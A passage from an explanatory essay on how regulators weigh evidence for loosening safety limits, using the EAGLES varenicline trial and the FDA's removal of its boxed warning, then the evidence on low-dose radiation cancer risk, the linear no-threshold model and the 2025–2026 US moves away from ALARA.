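The differences come from a statistical model that allows for region, so they do not exactly match the raw percentages.

For smokers without a psychiatric disorder, the result is about as reassuring as a trial of this size can be, because people on varenicline had fewer events than people on placebo. For smokers with a disorder, the increase was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes increases of up to 3.59 percentage points, or one extra case for every 28 people treated. Anthenelli and colleagues concluded that the drugs were highly unlikely to add more than 1.5 points in smokers without a disorder or 4 points in smokers with one. Among smokers with a disorder, severe events were about equally common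 on varenicline (14 cases) and placebo (13 cases).

The investigators chose the size of EAGLES so that they could estimate a 75 per cent increase in events to within about 1.6 percentage points. It was not a non-inferiority trial, and nobody set a tolerable increase in advance, so each side could choose one after seeing the results. If the FDA had decided beforehand to accept 2 extra points, varenicline would have passed for people without a psychiatric disorder and failed for people with one. If it had accepted 4, varenicline would have passed for both groups.

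The trial was also too small to show much about the risk of suicide. The only participant who died by suicide was taking the placebo. But by the rule of three, with no suicides among the 2,016 people on varenicline, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 over the study period, which would be unacceptable for a drug with millions of users.

### What the FDA did, and the objections

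In September 2016, ten members of an advisory panel voted to remove the warning, four to modify it and five to keep it (The Hospitalist, *FDA panel gives nod to removing boxed warning on varenicline*). That December the FDA (2016) removed the boxed warning for these effects from both drugs, saying the risk was "lower than previously suspected". It left a less prominent warning on the label, added the trial results, and advised patients to stop taking the drugs if their mood or behaviour changed. It also argued that the benefits of quitting outweighed the remaining risk, so its decision depended on the value of the drug as well as the size of the risk.

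Public Citizen's *FDA Wrong to Remove Chantix's Black Box Warning* objected that the agency had relied on a single study "incapable of ruling out severe side effects". Taken literally, this objection applies to every study, since the upper bound on a risk never reaches zero. The consumer group's complaint about how the investigators recorded harm is much stronger. Celia Winchell, who led the FDA's clinical review, told the panel that the written accounts of individual cases were "unusually uninformative" and that many seemed to have been generated automatically. Pfizer had found reporting problems at two overseas sites and dropped their data. In its briefing document, the FDA also criticised inconsistencies in how the company had recorded possible suicide cases, according to MM+M's *The FDA criticizes Pfizer's safety study for Chantix* (2016).

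Poor recording would tend to hide a difference between the drugs and the placebo. Anthenelli and colleagues partly answered this concern by pointing out that the trial detected a difference of about 4 points between smokers with and without psychiatric disorders, and that both groups had roughly as many events as expected. The interviewers therefore did not miss most of the events, but they could still have missed enough to hide an increase of 1 or 2 points.

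The result also depends on which events one counts. The FDA used a broader definition and found clinically significant events in 12.2 per cent of smokers with psychiatric disorders on varenicline, compared with 9.5 per cent on placebo. A rough calculation from those percentages gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0 to 5.4 points for the increase, which makes it borderline statistically significant. For bupropion, *Antidepressants for smoking cessation* concluded that the drug increases psychiatric side effects, even though EAGLES supplied more than 95 per cent of the review's data. The review had included mild events. In EAGLES, 38 per cent of people on bupropion reported some psychiatric complaint, often insomnia, compared with 30 per cent on placebo. Few people would want a boxed warning about insomnia, but it would be wrong to say simply that the trial found "no increase in psychiatric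 events".

### When the remaining doubt is small enough

Since some doubt always remains, a regulator has to decide how much to accept. Let p be the probability that the serious hazard is real, C the cost of keeping the limit, and L the loss if the regulator lifts it and the hazard turns out to be real. The expected loss from lifting the limit is p × L, so the regulator should lift it when p × L is less than C, or equivalently when p is below C/L. C and L have to be in the same units and cover the same period.

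Suppose the regulator starts with a 20 per cent probability, p, that the hazard is real. Each study returns a null result 20 per cent of the time if the hazard is real and 95 per cent of the time if it is not. Out of 1,000 such cases, the hazard is real in 200 and absent in 800. A first study returns a null result in 40 of the 200 and 760 of the 800. That makes 800 null results, and the hazard is real in 40 of them, so p falls to 5 per cent. A second null result leaves 8 real hazards among 730 cases, or about 1.1 per cent. A third brings p down to about 0.23 per cent and a fourth to about 0.05 per cent.

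If a warning causes 10 deaths because it puts people off a useful drug, and lifting it wrongly would cause 100, C/L is 10 per cent and the first null study is enough. If lifting it wrongly would cause 10,000 deaths, C/L is 0.1 per cent and the regulator has to wait for the fourth null study. Evidence that justifies loosening one limit can therefore be far too weak to justify loosening another. A study's power matters just as much. If the first study had had an 80 per cent chance of missing a real hazard, its null result would have reduced p only from 20 to about 17 per cent.

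Beard and colleagues reanalysed EAGLES using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. The null study in the example has a Bayes factor of 0.21 (20 divided by 95). For varenicline in EAGLES, the Bayes factor was 0.08 among smokers without a psychiatric disorder and 0.52 among those with one. Someone who initially put the probability of an effect at 20 per cent would lower it to about 2 per cent for the first group but only to about 12 per cent for the second. Beard and colleagues regard Bayes factors between one third and 3 as inconclusive, a range that includes the result for the second group. Their figures depend on the size of the effect they expected, which was an increase of about 5 percentage points for the psychiatric group. A suspected increase of 1 or 2 points would be harder to dismiss.

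### Studies that share a flaw

The fall from 20 to 0.05 per cent holds only if the four studies are independent, meaning that whatever makes one study miss a real hazard does not make the others more likely to miss it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all the studies share a flaw, such as a questionnaire that leaves out the relevant symptom, that produces a null result whether or not the hazard is real.

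| Null studies | p if the studies are independent | p with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 1.5% |

After four null results, the regulator's estimate of the hazard's probability is about thirty times too low. More studies of the same kind do not help. After ten null results, p is back up to about 2 per cent. Sound studies would probably have produced a false alarm by then, so an unbroken run of null results is evidence of the flaw. When C/L is 0.1 per cent, no number of these studies can justify loosening the limit, but one study with a different method might reveal the flaw.

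Before EAGLES, several large observational studies and several pooled analyses of earlier trials had found no increase in serious psychiatric events with varenicline. But Anthenelli and colleagues point out that most of those trials had not systematically asked about the symptoms. They also suspect that in the more recent observational studies, worried doctors had steered sicker patients away from varenicline. If so, its users would have looked healthy partly because the most vulnerable smokers were not taking it. Studying another 100,000 patients in the same way would have narrowed the confidence interval without removing any such bias.

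### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

The C/L rule treats the decision as a one-time choice, but usually the regulator can keep the limit for now and decide again when more evidence arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this choice for a natural area that somebody wants to develop. The owners can still develop the area later if they wait, but they cannot restore it once they have built on it. If they develop now, they lose the chance to act on anything they might learn later, and Arrow and Fisher showed that this is a loss even to a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

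The same reasoning applies to a safety limit if the harm from lifting it would be permanent. Suppose a limit costs 1 unit a year for ten years, the loss from lifting it wrongly is 100, and p has fallen to 5 per cent after one null study. C/L is 10 per cent, so under the simple rule the regulator would lift the limit now, at an expected loss of 5 units. But results from another study of the same quality are due in a year, and waiting for them costs 1 unit. If the result is null, the regulator lifts the limit, and the remaining chance of a mistake adds an expected loss of 1 unit. There is a nearly 9 per cent chance that the study reports a hazard, in which case the regulator keeps the limit for the other nine years, adding about 0.8 to the expected loss. The total is 2.8 units, so waiting is better even though p is below C/L.

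Lifting the limit at once can become better than waiting for a study if the harm stops when the limit returns. Suppose a real hazard would do 10 units of damage a year. If the regulator lifts the limit now and restores it if the study finds the hazard, the expected loss is about 2.2 units, compared with 2.7 for waiting. Waiting also has no benefit if nobody is running a study, or if the only way to learn about the hazard is to loosen the limit.

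The FDA waited for better evidence on varenicline. In 2014, Pfizer asked it to remove the drug's boxed warning, citing the pooled trials and observational studies. Citeline's *Chantix Meta-Analyses Not Enough To Remove Boxed Warning, FDA Argues* reports that the agency said the decision should wait for the EAGLES trial, which was about a year from completion. Most of the agency's advisers agreed, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA panel supports retaining Chantix boxed warning for now*. Waiting was sensible because the trial was already under way and did not depend on lifting the warning.

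But the delay also did harm, and some of that harm was irreversible too. In EAGLES, 33.5 per cent of people on varenicline stayed off cigarettes in the last four weeks of treatment, compared with 23.4 per cent on the patch and 12.5 per cent on placebo. Desai and colleagues found that the number of patients taking varenicline in the US veterans' health system fell by 68.7 per cent in the year after an FDA advisory of February 2008. Prescriptions under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, fell by 38 per cent. Desai and colleagues estimated that if use among veterans had held steady, about 20,500 more of them would have stopped smoking between 2009 and 2016, and 454 deaths might have been avoided.

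Desai and colleagues concede that readers may find the figure of 454 speculative. It relies on quit rates and death rates from other populations, and the veterans' system had issued its own warnings after a hostile hearing in Congress. Opponents of the drug would estimate much less harm from the warning. *FDA Advisory Committee Split on Black-Box Warning on Varenicline (CHANTIX)* (2017), an article in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, says that nicotine replacement works just as well. If that were true, a warning that moved smokers from varenicline to patches would do almost no harm. EAGLES found that varenicline worked better than the patch alone, although a smaller trial in which everyone knew their treatment found no clear difference. In any case, a regulator who counts only the harm that might follow from loosening is in effect setting C to zero, and will never find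 enough evidence to loosen anything.

### When a limit hides the hazard

If nobody has been hurt in the years a limit has been in force, the hazard may be small, or it may be large but controlled by the limit. People who want to loosen a limit often cite such a record. But when a limit is fully effective, a clean record is equally likely whether the hazard is small or large, so it has a Bayes factor of 1 and p stays at 20 per cent however many years go by. The rule of three still applies, but it gives an upper bound on the risk with the limit in place.

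After the FDA's warnings about varenicline, the veterans' health system required doctors to assess patients for suicide risk before prescribing the drug and to keep checking them afterwards. If few of those patients went on to harm themselves, the drug might be harmless, or the doctors might have kept it away from the people it would have harmed. Nobody could tell which from the records of treated patients alone.

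To separate the effect of a safety limit from the effect of the hazard, investigators need to compare people exposed with the limit in place and similar people exposed without it. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups similar, because nobody's judgement about who is vulnerable affects who gets the exposure. EAGLES randomised prescribing by having a computer determine which smokers with psychiatric disorders got varenicline, so doctors' fears about the drug could no longer make its users look healthier than everyone else.

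The EAGLES trial of varenicline had some safeguards that ordinary patients lack. The investigators excluded smokers who were at high risk of suicide or whose illness was unstable. They scheduled up to 15 visits and 11 telephone calls over 24 weeks, and anyone who got substantially worse saw a mental health professional, who could recommend treatment or withdrawal from the study. These precautions were ethically necessary, but they may have prevented some of the drug's worst effects. The trial therefore measured the risk for stable patients under close supervision, and it is weaker evidence about unstable patients who take the drug for three months without seeing a clinician.

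When random assignment is too dangerous or impossible, investigators can compare places with and without the limit, or the years before and after it began. These comparisons are less reliable because places and periods differ in other ways. Investigators can also count how often the limit actually stopped something. If doctors screened 10,000 patients and turned none away, the screening cannot explain the good record. But if they turned away 500, the good record provides little evidence of what would have happened to those patients.

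## Low-dose radiation: a hazard too small to measure directly

Ionising radiation carries enough energy to damage DNA, and large doses are known to cause cancer. But most people who work with radiation, or live near a reactor, receive doses far too small for any study to have measured their effect. Regulators therefore calculate the risk with a model, and people who want looser radiation limits often attack that model.

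### Units of dose

The gray (Gy) measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. The sievert (Sv) adjusts this figure for how damaging the type of radiation is and how sensitive the exposed organs are. For X-rays and gamma rays that reach the whole body evenly, the two units give the same number. Doses are usually given in thousandths of these units (mGy or mSv). US regulators still use the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

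A whole-body CT scan delivers about 10 mSv, according to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident* reports that the average Belgian received about 4.6 mSv in 2006 from natural and medical sources together. The US limits are 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. Researchers generally call anything below 100 mSv a low dose.

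### The linear no-threshold model

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. In its simplest form:

added lifetime risk = a × D

D is the dose and a is the slope, or the risk per sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, uses a slope of about 5 per cent per sievert for fatal cancer. A dose of 50 mSv adds a 0.25 per cent (1 in 400) chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. A dose of 1 mSv adds a 0.005 per cent (1 in 20,000) chance.

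About 20 per cent of Americans can expect to die of a solid cancer, meaning any cancer except those of the blood, such as leukaemia. The model predicts that a dose of 50 mSv would raise a person's risk from 20 to about 20.25 per cent, and that 1 mSv would raise it to about 20.005 per cent. If 10 million people each received 1 mSv, the model predicts 500 deaths on top of the 2 million that would happen anyway.

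Epidemiologists usually work with a relative version:

cancer rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × D)

Here β is the excess relative risk per gray. If β is 0.5, a dose of 1 Gy raises the cancer rate by half and 100 mGy raises it by 5 per cent. That 5 per cent is relative to the baseline, so it adds one percentage point for someone with a 20 per cent baseline risk.

Pawel and Boyd, of the EPA, count a model as linear no-threshold (LNT) if the excess risk is approximately proportional to dose at low doses and there is no threshold dose. The dose-response curve therefore need not be perfectly straight. A formula with an added D² term can meet this definition, because as the dose falls, the squared term shrinks much faster than the dose and matters little at low doses.

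Skin burns have a threshold dose because radiation must kill many cells at once to cause them, whereas cancer can start from a single altered cell. Radiation protection therefore treats cancer as a random effect, meaning that the dose changes its probability but not its severity. At low doses, most cells escape radiation altogether and nearly all the others are hit by only one particle. Halving the dose then halves the number of cells hit, but each of those cells suffers as much damage as before. If one hit can occasionally start a cancer, the risk should shrink in proportion to the dose and disappear only at zero. In *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation*, Brenner, Doll and colleagues (2003) used biophysical arguments of this kind to judge that a straight line was the best way to extrapolate risk to lower doses. They also expected the line to underestimate the risk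 of some cancers and overestimate that of others.

*The Response of Living Organisms to Low Radiation Environment* traces the linear no-threshold (LNT) model to 1926, when the geneticist Hermann Muller found that high levels of radiation could multiply the mutation rate in the offspring of fruit flies by as much as 150. In 1977, the ICRP formally separated random effects from those with a threshold dose. It warned that assuming a straight-line relationship between dose and risk was deliberately cautious, and that the true risk at low doses might be lower. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted LNT in its 1991 rules, it called the choice a matter of policy because nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer.

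Scientists estimate the slope for low doses by starting with people who received high ones. The ICRP's current figures come mainly from cancers among the Japanese bomb survivors. According to *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, the ICRP fitted separate models to 11 types of cancer, adjusting for sex and age. It then halved the slope for solid cancers because it judged that radiation does less harm per unit of dose when the dose is small or spread over time. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. One gray raised the survivors' death rate from solid cancer by about 42 per cent, which on a 20 per cent baseline comes to 8.4 percentage points, and half of that is 4.2. The halving is a scientific judgement, so even supporters of LNT could defend a slope twice as steep as the one in use.

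### Why nobody can count the extra cancers

David Brenner, who runs a radiation research centre at Columbia University, told WXXI News that researchers are looking for "a very small increase in cancer risk over a very large background". Suppose N people each receive a dose D, which raises each person's risk of dying of cancer by a × D, and a share b of them would die of cancer anyway. The radiation adds N × a × D deaths, while chance alone makes the number of cancer deaths vary by roughly √(N × b). The extra deaths are detectable only if they are several times larger than this variation, so N must exceed some multiple of b/(a × D)². Dividing the dose by 10 therefore multiplies the number of people needed by 100.

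*Health Risk and Biological Effects of Cardiac Ionising Imaging* cites an estimate that researchers would need more than 5 million people to measure the cancer risk from 10 mSv or less. Under the inverse-square rule, the number falls to 50,000 for 100 mSv and 500 for 1,000 mSv. These figures are the standard illustration of the problem. The last column of the table gives a more exact calculation for comparing an exposed group with an unexposed one. It assumes the ICRP's slope, a 20 per cent baseline, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and that everybody is followed until death.

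| Dose | Added lifetime risk | Standard illustration | People needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 5% | 500 | 1,100 |
| 100 mSv | 0.5% | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 0.05% | 5 million | 10 million |
| 1 mSv | 0.005% | 500 million | 1 billion |

Even if someone could recruit 20 million people, the exposed and unexposed groups would have to be almost identical in every other respect. Suppose smokers are 10 percentage points more likely than non-smokers to die of cancer. If the share of smokers were half a percentage point higher in the exposed group, its cancer death rate would be 0.05 percentage points higher, which is the entire predicted effect of 10 mSv.

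### The atomic-bomb survivors

The Life Span Study has followed about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. Its investigators estimated each survivor's dose from where they were and what shielded them. Earlier analyses found that cancer risk rose linearly with dose. The 2025 review *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* reports that, at age 70, people exposed at 30 had an excess relative risk per gray of 0.47 for developing a solid cancer and 0.42 for dying of one.

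The review reports that, in the latest figures for both cancer cases and deaths, risk may rise more steeply at higher doses. If so, a straight line fitted to the whole dose range would overstate the risk at low doses. The reasons for this pattern are unclear but may include differences between types of cancer and the way analysts adjust the highest doses. The best fit for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, has a threshold dose of 630 mGy, whereas a straight line adequately describes most other cancer sites.

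Direct evidence from the survivors is weaker at lower doses. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* notes that one early analysis found a significant excess of solid cancers below 100 mSv. A later one found a significant increase among women at 125 to 175 mGy but not at 20 to 125 mGy, and no significant increase among men below 300 mGy. Each dose band contains far fewer people than the whole study, so the result for men doesn't show that doses up to 300 mGy are safe for them.

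Researchers also dispute the doses themselves. In 2025, Ohtaki and colleagues reported unusually high cancer mortality west of the explosion in Hiroshima and inferred that men there had received more than 2 Sv from residual radiation, such as fallout. *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*, a commentary on their paper, points out that established estimates are about 20 to 30 mGy, roughly a hundredth as much. It describes the geographical pattern as real but not fully explained. If Ohtaki and colleagues were right, some survivors whom other researchers counted as lightly exposed would have received very large doses.

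Atomic bomb survivors are an imperfect guide to radiation risk in modern workplaces. They received their doses almost instantly, while nuclear workers accumulate theirs over decades. They may also have been hardier than average, since they had lived through the bombing and its aftermath.

### Nuclear workers

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) avoids the first of these problems. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) combined records from 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States who had worn radiation badges. They had accumulated an average of about 18 mGy over their careers. By the end of the study 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The researchers compared workers of the same country, age, sex, birth period and social class, and ignored doses from the last ten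 years because radiation takes time to cause a fatal tumour.

Across all doses, the rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray. The researchers then repeated the analysis using only the lower doses.

| Cumulative dose included | Excess relative rate per gray | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–400 mGy | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
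| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

The estimate for 0 to 100 mGy implies that 100 mGy raises the death rate by about 11 per cent. This is the best direct evidence that doses in the low range cause cancer. It also suggests that the line is steeper at lower doses, the opposite of the curve in the recent survivor data. The estimates in the last two rows are much less certain. Roughly converting the 90 per cent intervals to the usual, wider 95 per cent ones would make the interval for 0 to 50 mGy just reach zero. Below 20 mGy, the data are compatible with a benefit, no effect, or a slope nearly eight times the overall estimate.

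Richardson and colleagues had no individual records of smoking. If the more exposed workers had smoked more, deaths from chronic lung disease should also have risen with dose. The estimated slope for these deaths was 0.12 per gray, but its interval of −0.43 to 0.68 is too wide to rule out a good deal of extra smoking. A more convincing check was to leave out every cancer associated with smoking. The slope for the remaining solid cancers was still 0.52 per gray, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.99.

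The difference between generations of workers is harder to explain. The slope was 1.22 for people hired in 1958 or later but 0.20 for those hired earlier. Early badges measured dose less accurately, and such errors tend to flatten a slope. But the two groups also differ in other ways, such as time since exposure, so it isn't clear that the higher figure is right.

Radiation's effect is clearer for leukaemia than for solid cancers because leukaemia is rarer and radiation raises its rate more steeply. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) gives an INWORKS estimate for leukaemia of 2.68 per gray, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.13 to 4.55.

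Most other worker studies also find that cancer risk rises with dose, but less steeply. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) covers 167,003 people on the British register of radiation workers, followed for an average of 32 years. Their death rate from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28 per cent per sievert, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 53 per cent. Many of these workers are also in INWORKS, so the study does not independently confirm the INWORKS result. At Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant where some workers received very high doses, the increase per unit of dose was only a quarter to a third of the INWORKS figure, but the plant's early dose records are poor.

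The Million Person Study aims to follow about a million American workers and veterans, and its investigators publish results for one group at a time. The results for a single group can be too imprecise to test LNT. Among workers at the rocket and reactor company Rocketdyne, the estimated change in solid cancers at 100 mGy was a 2 per cent fall, with a 95 per cent interval from an 18 per cent fall to a 17 per cent rise. LNT predicts a rise of about 4 per cent, which is well within that interval.

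In 2020, Hauptmann, Daniels and colleagues, in *Epidemiological Studies of Low-Dose Ionizing Radiation and Cancer*, brought together 26 studies with average doses below 100 mGy. If radiation had no effect at such doses, about half the studies should show a positive slope by chance. For solid cancers, 16 of 22 did, and for leukaemia, 17 of 20. When they removed the positive studies that bias might have inflated, 12 of the remaining 18 solid-cancer studies were positive, which could easily be chance, but the majority for leukaemia was still statistically significant. Pooling the studies of adults gave a 2.9 per cent increase in solid cancers at 100 mGy, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.1 to 4.7 per cent. But some people in a study with an average below 100 mGy can have received more than that, and the more heavily exposed minority has a large influence on the slope.

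Fallout studies add some support. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality*, which examines people living around the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, reports results consistent with an earlier study there. That study found an excess relative risk of 1.77 per sievert for solid cancers, about four times the figure for atomic bomb survivors. The villagers wore no radiation badges, so researchers had to reconstruct their doses, which makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

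### Places with high natural background

If LNT is right, people who live on ground unusually rich in thorium or uranium should get slightly more cancer than their neighbours. A Chinese study instead estimated a 10 per cent fall in solid cancers at 100 mGy, but the interval ran from a 25 per cent fall to a 10 per cent rise. Hauptmann and colleagues note that the investigators lost track of more people in the low-radiation areas than in the high-radiation ones. In Switzerland, researchers found that childhood cancers increased with background radiation, with an estimated excess of 280 per cent at 100 mGy and an interval of 80 to 480 per cent. A British study found a similar excess for solid cancers in children, but its interval included zero.

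The coastal town of Guarapari in Brazil has radioactive monazite sand. *Effect of Natural Ionizing Radiation on Health Indicators* estimates that residents of the town and nearby Meaípe accumulate between about 256 and 3,990 mSv by age 70, and reports no more cancer there than in the comparison areas. If everyone had received the highest dose, this would be strong evidence against LNT, which predicts about 20 extra deaths per 100 people at that dose. At the lowest dose, LNT predicts just over 1 per 100, which differences in diet, age or medical care could easily hide. The researchers compared whole towns, so their figures cannot show whether the people with the highest doses had more cancer than their neighbors.

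### A gentler slope, a threshold or a benefit

Most of the scientific argument is about the slope. Cells have more time to repair themselves when a dose arrives slowly, so many scientists divide the high-dose slope by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor". The ICRP uses a factor of two. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that slow exposure was less harmful. They compared their slope of 0.52 per gray with 0.32 for male bomb survivors exposed between the ages of 20 and 60. Halving the survivors' figure gives 0.16, which is below the INWORKS interval but within the intervals from the British register and the pooled studies of adults. The worker data are therefore evidence against a large reduction, but they don't rule out a factor of two.

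Supporters of a threshold dose think the body can fully repair or remove small amounts of damage. Normal metabolism constantly produces molecules that attack DNA, and the body neutralises these molecules, repairs broken DNA and destroys cells it cannot repair. Laboratory experiments suggest that these defences work better at low doses than at high ones. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine cited such findings when they argued against using LNT to estimate the risk of very small doses. Critics of LNT add that it frightens patients away from useful scans and makes society spend money preventing deaths that would never have occurred.

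Effective repair does not by itself produce a threshold. If cells correctly repair 999 of every 1,000 dangerous breaks, doubling the dose still doubles the number left unrepaired. If they repair 9,999 of every 10,000 at low doses, the risk per unit of dose is a tenth as large in that range, but it still reaches zero only at zero dose. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made this argument in 2012, and thought a threshold possible only if repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single radiation track could do no harm. They also saw no reason why the body's later defences should stop tumours started by radiation any better than tumours that arise on their own.

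Gilbert, Little and colleagues (2020) reviewed the human and laboratory evidence together in *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies*. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, they concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv). This judgement rests on the whole body of evidence. No single study could establish it, since even INWORKS cannot detect an effect below 20 mGy. Gilbert and colleagues also argue that errors in recorded doses are very unlikely to create a false dose-response relationship and more often hide a real one.

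A threshold that low would give limited support for looser limits. If it applied to a person's lifetime dose, the average Belgian would pass it before the age of three, and every later dose would add risk at the full rate. It would matter more if it applied to each separate exposure, because the body might then recover completely between small doses.

Supporters of hormesis go further and argue that low doses protect people. They point to the adaptive response, in which cells exposed to a small dose sometimes better withstand a larger one later. *Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities* claims that modern population studies show no increase in cancer at doses up to 100 mSv. INWORKS contradicts this, and many studies that found no increase were too small to detect the increase LNT predicts.

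Studies of Misasa, a Japanese spa town famous for its radon, show how weak the direct evidence for a benefit can be. Its residents had lower cancer mortality than the Japanese average, especially from lung cancer. Residents of Beppu, a spa with much less radon, had no such advantage. Six years later, researchers grouped people in the Misasa area by the radon levels in their houses and found no difference in cancer mortality. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis*, which generally favors the idea of a benefit, reports both results. It also notes that places with high background radiation are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner.

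In 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received three petitions to abandon LNT, based largely on hormesis. It denied them in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for hormesis and no support for it among the main scientific advisory bodies. Adaptive responses in cultured cells are real, but they would lower cancer rates only if they lasted for years and outweighed any damage from the radiation.

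### What the evidence permits

At around 100 mSv, the worker studies and the survivor data together make a real cancer risk much more likely than none. At 10 mSv, direct evidence cannot establish whether radiation causes cancer, prevents it or has no effect. If the baseline risk of fatal cancer is 20 per cent, the INWORKS interval for doses below 20 mGy implies that 10 mGy could cause a fatal cancer in as many as 1 person in 120 or prevent one in as many as 1 in 375. LNT predicts that this dose causes a fatal cancer in about 1 person in 2,000, so the upper bound from direct measurement is about 16 times the model's estimate.

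No measurement shows whether a dose of 10 mSv is harmless. The estimate that such a dose kills 1 person in 2,000 comes from the linear model, which has better support than its rivals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the linear model in its 2026 proposal for this reason.

### Studies that could narrow the dispute

Following the INWORKS workers for longer will help, since about two-thirds of them were still alive when the last analysis ended. Most of the survivors wore more accurate badges than earlier workers, and their deaths could show whether the steeper slope among later recruits is real. Smoking histories for even a sample of them would remove one of the main doubts. But longer follow-up cannot settle what happens below 20 mGy. Distinguishing a slope of 0.5 per gray from zero in that range would take about thirty times as many cancer deaths, and deaths among the surviving workers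 can at most roughly triple the number.

The effects of low doses are easier to detect in children, who are more sensitive to radiation and have not smoked or worked with asbestos. Hauptmann and colleagues pooled studies of childhood exposure and estimated that 100 mGy adds 284 per cent to the leukaemia rate, compared with 16 per cent for adults, although the interval for children runs from 37 to 532 per cent. Childhood leukaemia is rare, so investigators would still need national cancer registries covering millions of children, and good estimates of the radiation in each child's home or the dose from each CT scan. Studies of CT scans are also harder to interpret because doctors order scans for children who are already ill, and some of those illnesses may themselves raise the risk of cancer.

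Laboratory work could explain how the harm occurs, as it did for saccharin. If biologists found a mark that only radiation leaves in tumours, epidemiologists could count the marked tumours and ignore the rest. The background rate would fall from 20 per cent to almost nothing, and a study of ordinary size could measure the effect of a few millisieverts. Without such a mark, researchers can use experiments on how cells repair radiation damage to show that the dose-response line should curve, but they need studies of people to measure by how much.

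## ALARA and the US radiation rules of 2025 and 2026

If the linear model is right, doses below the legal limit still carry some risk. Regulators have dealt with that risk mainly through ALARA, the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". It obliges employers to look for reasonable ways to reduce doses even well below the limit.

Suppose four workers repairing a valve would each receive 8 mSv. The US limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, so the job is legal as planned. Under ALARA, the plant's operator must also consider whether shielding, remote tools or a quicker method would reduce the dose, and whether the reduction is worth the money and trouble. If shielding halved the dose, the four workers would avoid a total of 16 mSv. On the ICRP's slope, that is a 1 in 1,250 chance of preventing one death from cancer. The operator can reject the shielding if it costs far more than that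 benefit is worth.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traces this duty to 1959, when the ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable". The ICRP later changed the wording to "as low as reasonably achievable", which puts more weight on whether a reduction is worth its cost. It now calls the process optimisation.

ALARA matters more in the United States than in countries that follow the ICRP's recommended limits. Around 1990 the ICRP cut its limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its limit at 50. American workers therefore depend on ALARA for protection between 20 and 50 mSv a year, a range that the ICRP's limit would mostly rule out.

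### Earlier attempts to change the rules

The Commission's staff tried for years to bring the rules closer to the ICRP's. In 2012 the commissioners told them not to prepare a lower limit for workers. Two years later the staff asked for comments on the remaining changes and received 90 individual replies and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely because the writers doubted the safety benefits would justify the cost. The Commission abandoned the project in 2016, saying the existing rules provided adequate protection.

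Meanwhile, three petitioners had asked in February 2015 for looser rules. Besides an end to reliance on LNT, their requests included:

- a limit for workers of 100 mSv a year instead of 50
- the same limit for the public, which would have been a hundredfold increase
- no ALARA, on the grounds that low doses are beneficial
- no lower limits for pregnant women, fetuses and children.

When the Commission denied the petitions in August 2021, it defended ALARA against commenters who blamed it for excessive costs and for holding back the nuclear industry. The Commission explained that a company complied if it had taken reasonable measures to track doses and, where necessary, reduce them, and that it did not have to reach the lowest possible dose or use every available method. In its 2026 proposal, the Commission writes that this description "remains true today" but that ALARA has not worked as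 intended.

### The order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Section 5(b) required the agency to reconsider its reliance on LNT and ALARA, and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". Under a determinate limit, a company that keeps doses below a fixed limit has done all that the law requires.

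The Energy Department, which makes the radiation rules for its own laboratories and nuclear sites, decided to drop ALARA before the Commission did. It based the decision on a July 2025 technical report from one of those laboratories, Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory also suggested raising the public dose limit, partly to make people more accepting of radiation. That reason concerns public opinion and would apply whether or not low doses were harmless. The Commission considered the suggestion and left the general public limit at 1 mSv a year.

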